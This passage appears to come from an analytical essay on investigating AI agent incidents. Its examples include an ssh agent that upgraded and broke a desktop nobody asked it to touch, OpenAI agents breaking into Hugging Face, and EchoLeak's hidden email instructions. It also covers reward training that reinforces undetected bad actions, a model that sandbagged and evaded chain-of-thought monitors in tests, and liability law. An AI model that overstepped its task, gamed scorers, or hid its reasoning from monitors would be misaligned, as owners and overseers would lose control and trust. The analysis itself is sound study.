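Shlegeris might have wanted to let the agent keep its administrator rights so it could maintain the desktop on other days. He would then have needed to know what led to the upgrade. Someone could check the table's predictions for the ssh case with the kind of rerun proposed earlier.

| Situation after the login | If the agent is completing a pattern | If the agent is pursuing an up-to-date machine |
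|---|---|---|
| The banner doesn't mention updates | Upgrades become much rarer | The agent checks for updates itself and installs what it finds |
| The usual upgrade command doesn't work | It tries a familiar workaround or moves on to something else | It keeps looking for a route, including unfamiliar ones |
| Everything is up to date, but an old banner still announces 227 updates | It often starts an upgrade anyway | It finds that there is nothing to install and leaves the packages alone |
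| An upgrade has just finished successfully | More checks and upgrades may follow, because the text is full of them | The upgrading stops |

If the agent mostly behaved as in the middle column, turning off the banner's update notice would be a sensible fix. If it behaved as in the right-hand column, the same fix would seem to work until the agent ran on a machine where it came across the updates some other way. Real results would probably be mixed, like those of the maze agent that reached its goal but also picked up useless keys. The owner would then need both remedies.

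Developers face a similar choice in training. If the upgrade came from imitating guides, they could add examples of administrators who log in, report back and stop. If reward training made the agent less likely to stop, they would have to change the scoring.

Suppose an agent asked to log in to a desktop succeeds in all eight attempts, but in two of them it also upgrades the machine. If a successful login scores 1 whatever else happens, all eight attempts score 1. In the basic form of reward training described earlier, each attempt gets a push equal to its score minus the average, so every push is zero and the upgrades continue. If the scorer deducts 0.5 for an unrequested upgrade, the average falls to 0.875. The six attempts without upgrades then get an upward push of 0.125, and the two with upgrades get a downward push of 0.375.

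This works only if the scorer detects both upgrades. If it misses one, the average is 0.9375, and that upgrade gets the same upward push of 0.0625 as the clean attempts. In a commentary published by the Brussels university VUB, the mathematician Ann Dooms blames this kind of failure for the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. She says they could improve their scores through undesirable actions that the system didn't detect, and she thinks the remedy is a better reward function.

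Training with a poor scorer could give a habitual agent a few bad habits, which might not carry over to very different machines. An agent that selects actions for their outcomes could learn something more general, such as which changes a scorer can detect. Developers who suspect this should test the retrained agent where it has reason to think nobody is checking.

### Finding out what went wrong

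Aviation accident investigators trace a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to the last mistake in the cockpit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents. It mentions Shlegeris's accident as an example of how tools can contribute, but doesn't analyse it.

The framework has three categories. System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

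Ezell and his co-authors define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, and say the term doesn't imply a human-like mental state. An investigator can therefore record a "decision-making" error without settling whether the agent has a mind. An investigator who applied the framework to the ssh session might consider causes like these.

| Possible cause | Category | What would help to confirm it |
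|---|---|---|
| The standing instructions told the model to continue without the user | System | The instructions, and reruns without that line |
| The scaffold ran commands that the model had offered as advice for later | System | The scaffold's code and its record of what it ran |
| Training rewarded finished work more than stopping | System | Anthropic's training records |
| The request didn't say where to stop | Contextual | The request, and reruns with an end point |
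| The account had rights that the task didn't need | Contextual | The desktop's account settings |
| The banner announced 227 updates | Contextual | The banner, and reruns without it |
| The agent overlooked the new kernel's missing initrd | Cognitive (observation) | The command's output and the model's next message |
| It took the upgrade to be complete after the first reboot | Cognitive (understanding) | The model's messages and apt's own records |
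| It misjudged what the user wanted | Cognitive (decision-making) | The messages before the upgrade, and reruns that state what the user wants |
| It started a second upgrade on top of the first | Cognitive (execution) | The commands and the desktop's list of processes |

In this framework, cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the other factors. For example, the agent started the second upgrade after the scaffold's 15-second limit had cut off the first. An investigator who wrote down only "the agent ran two upgrades at once" would miss the time limit, which is what Shlegeris could most easily have changed.

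The published log contains the instructions, the messages and the commands' output. It doesn't contain apt's own records from the desktop, which could show how far the upgrade had got when the machine first rebooted. Ezell and colleagues also want the exact model version and settings such as the temperature, so that a session can be replayed. They recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so if nobody reports an accident for a month, the company may have no copy left.

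Applying the framework raises again the question of whether agents pursue goals, because its list of decision-making errors includes both choosing the wrong goal and improperly falling back on a rule of thumb. Judging from the log, the unrequested upgrade could be either.

They run into the same problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private information. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Teaching a model to spot such instructions would help in the first case but not in the second, and we can't tell from public information which it was.

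### Did OpenAI's agents "go rogue"?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, headlines called them rogue. People have argued about the word since.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because "it was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also rejects the idea that the agent simply did as it was told, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

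Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, uses "rogue AI" more narrowly than Hobbhahn, for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The ssh agent went slightly rogue in Hobbhahn's sense, because nobody intended the upgrade, but it was far from rogue in Hammond's.

Several critics want to drop the word. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, argues that it hides what people at OpenAI did. They switched off the model's safety mechanisms, gave it no way to quit, included some tasks that no model had ever solved, and didn't monitor the run. He also objects to calling a thousand copies of one model a hive mind and prefers "stochastic flock", because he thinks that wrongly attributing a mind to the system affects how people interpret words like "coordinate". Dooms similarly complains that humanising the agents shields serious technical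 blunders from scrutiny.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares an agent's long run to a game of telephone in which a program carries out every message. He argues that the result will almost certainly be a garbled version of the original aim. He thinks companies should stop such experiments, and suggests that it would be safer to improve security by having a person work interactively with a model trained on hacking. One reader replied that having a person approve every request doesn't scale.

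Another reader defended describing the agents as having goals by asking what would have happened if they hadn't "believed" that a scorer would look at how they reached their answers. If the agents did have goals, they wouldn't have done many of the things they did without that belief. An experimenter could test this prediction. It is hard to derive from the telephone comparison, which gives a reason to expect drift but not in any particular direction.

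The critics are right that better isolation and monitoring might well have prevented the break-in, and Haldar sensibly recommends looking hard at the scaffold before explaining the incident by the model's aims. But weak safeguards don't explain why models keep finding ways around them. Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that people who worry about AI always expected such failures to happen this way, with an AI doing what it was told by means nobody wanted. He thinks the incident followed naturally from two familiar facts, that models had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years and that they had recently become very good at hacking.

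If that tendency is real, a company that treats every incident as a separate configuration error will fix one gap and be surprised by the next. *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar incidents. The repetition fits both accounts, because several companies set up their tests incorrectly and their agents then exploited the mistakes.

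The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, dismisses talk of rogue systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But one of its stated reasons is that OpenAI knew its models often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. That is a claim about goal-directed behaviour, although it doesn't attribute malice or a mind to the models.

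Developers can measure whether an agent stays within its scope and authorization without settling whether it decides anything. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The ssh agent would not have met that standard either, whatever caused the upgrade.

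### Responsibility without intention

Many crimes and civil claims depend on intent. Someone who breaks into a company's network on purpose commits a crime, while someone who reaches the wrong server by mistyping an address usually doesn't. If an agent breaks into a network, a rule that requires intent may apply to nobody when the agent can't intend anything and its owner didn't intend the break-in.

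Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. This is a problem for the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, argued in an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times that even if an agent did something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

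Some lawyers think recklessness offers a way around this. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could be liable under one clause of the statute if it disabled an agent's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. That clause covers reckless damage but still requires intentional access, so the difficulty remains. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compares such a company to a tiger's owner who didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but left the cage unlocked, knowing that it could.

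In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose to stop looking for the machine's intention. They use "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. In their view, a human agent has intentions and an AI program doesn't, at least not in the way people do. But the law already has two ways to deal with intentions that are missing or hard to prove.

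The law has two ways to judge conduct without proof of what someone wanted. One is to ascribe an intention. If someone knows that an act is practically certain to injure another person and does it anyway, the law treats them as having intended the injury. The other is to apply an outside standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, so a careless driver is liable for a crash whatever he was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use them. Nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human employee with an AI program.

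Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes insists on a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant understood how his words would come across. Without that requirement, fear of prosecution might keep people from speaking lawfully. Ayres and Balkin argue that this requirement protects human liberty, which programs don't have, so there is no reason to give programs the same benefit. One objection is that strict duties may also discourage people from building or using helpful programs, and those people do have a liberty to protect. Requiring only reasonable care partly answers this objection.

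Suppose a contractor's agent logs in to a client's server, upgrades it unasked and leaves it unable to start. Under this proposal, a court would ask whether a reasonable contractor would have left an agent alone with administrator rights and an instruction to keep going. It could also ask whether the scaffold's author should have separated commands to run from commands offered as advice, and whether the developer had trained the model carefully. The court could answer these questions without finding out whether the agent decided on the upgrade. But it would need to know what a reasonable person could have foreseen. That depends on what such agents tend to do, so the experiments on cues and goals would still be useful as evidence about the risk.

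In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a list of factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate this question from legal status, so a court could attribute intent to a system without granting it any rights. On this approach, whether an agent made a slip or followed a plan could directly affect a case, whereas Ayres and Balkin would mostly hold the responsible people liable without relying on that distinction.

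Under California's AB 316, people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the law on 13 October 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* describes it as a response to cases like that of Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity. The contractor could still use other defences, such as arguing that somebody else was at fault.

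A Texas AI law that took effect the same day puts more emphasis on intentional misconduct, the law firm Baker Botts notes. A careless contractor might therefore have less to fear from that law than from a claim in California.

The California case against OpenAI doesn't depend on proving what any agent intended either. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and asks the court to order it to stop and to pay money. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning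 that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### Can reasoning text still show intent?

Investigators who want to know what an agent was trying to do usually start with its chain of thought. Newport thinks this is a mistake. He argues that models sometimes make up plausible reasons afterwards, and that a model may write about plotting because its training text contains many stories in which AI systems plot. The experiments on steered tool calls described earlier partly support him, since the models invented reasons for choices the researchers had imposed.

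This kind of evidence is also getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

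These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, so they don't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so some incriminating text may be missing because Astra committed fewer violations. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

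The decline matters more when an investigator finds no revealing remark than when they find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes something revealing in 60% of cases when it knowingly exceeds its task, and in 2% when it does so by mistake. An investigator who starts out 50% confident that the agent knew should be 97% confident after finding such a remark, and 29% confident after finding none. If a newer model writes something revealing in only 20% of the cases where it knowingly exceeds its task, finding a remark still raises the investigator's confidence to 91%, but finding none lowers it only to 45%. An overseer may therefore learn very little from the absence of such remarks in the chain of thought of a model like Astra.

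Investigators need to check even a revealing remark against what the agent did. If a model writes that an action is outside its scope and then takes it, they know at least that this information was in the text when the model chose. That can justify calling the behaviour a violation of a stated limit. To find out whether the remark influenced the choice, they have to edit the text and run the model again.

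Researchers may come to rely more on a model's internal activity. Alexander describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos found the answer key to a test. Anthropic happened to be trying out a tool that translates internal activity into words, and the tool produced text about the model covering its tracks. Such a translation can also be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the model's own written account. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worry that other companies might extend a design used in Astra until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. Investigators would then have to work from internal activity and behaviour alone.

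### The cost of each mistake

People who treat a goal-pursuing agent as a mere text generator will tend to remove the cue that prompts an action and leave the agent's goal unchanged. For example, they turn off the login banner, see fewer upgrades and then give the agent more access. They may also block one command and expect that to be enough. This mistake becomes more serious as agents become more capable, because they can find more ways around a limit.

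The opposite mistake is to treat a slip as a plan. If Shlegeris had concluded that his agent was trying to control his desktop, he might have given up a useful tool or spent weeks looking for hidden motives. The scaffold would still have run the model's advice as commands, and it could have rebooted the next machine in the middle of an upgrade. Developers can make this mistake on a larger scale by training a model against ambitions it doesn't have. A company may even benefit from saying its AI escaped, if that sounds more impressive than admitting it set up the test badly.

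Someone who has to choose between the two assumptions can compare their costs. If $p$ is the probability that the agent is pursuing a goal of its own, $C_m$ the cost of missing it and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, it makes sense to prepare for a goal when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_m + C_f}$$

On a home desktop with a good backup, failing to notice an agent's goal might be twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 33%. On a hospital's server it might be fifty times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 2%. The formula applies only to precautions. Believing that the agent has a goal, or accusing it of one in an incident report, requires stronger evidence than a 2% chance.

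The possible harms are also less unequal than they appear in the formula if preparing for a goal takes attention away from ordinary faults. An overseer with one afternoon should probably fix the scaffold and remove the unneeded permissions before trying to find out what the agent was trying to achieve. Looking for a goal becomes more worthwhile if the agent keeps exceeding its task after those repairs, especially if it does so in a different way each time.
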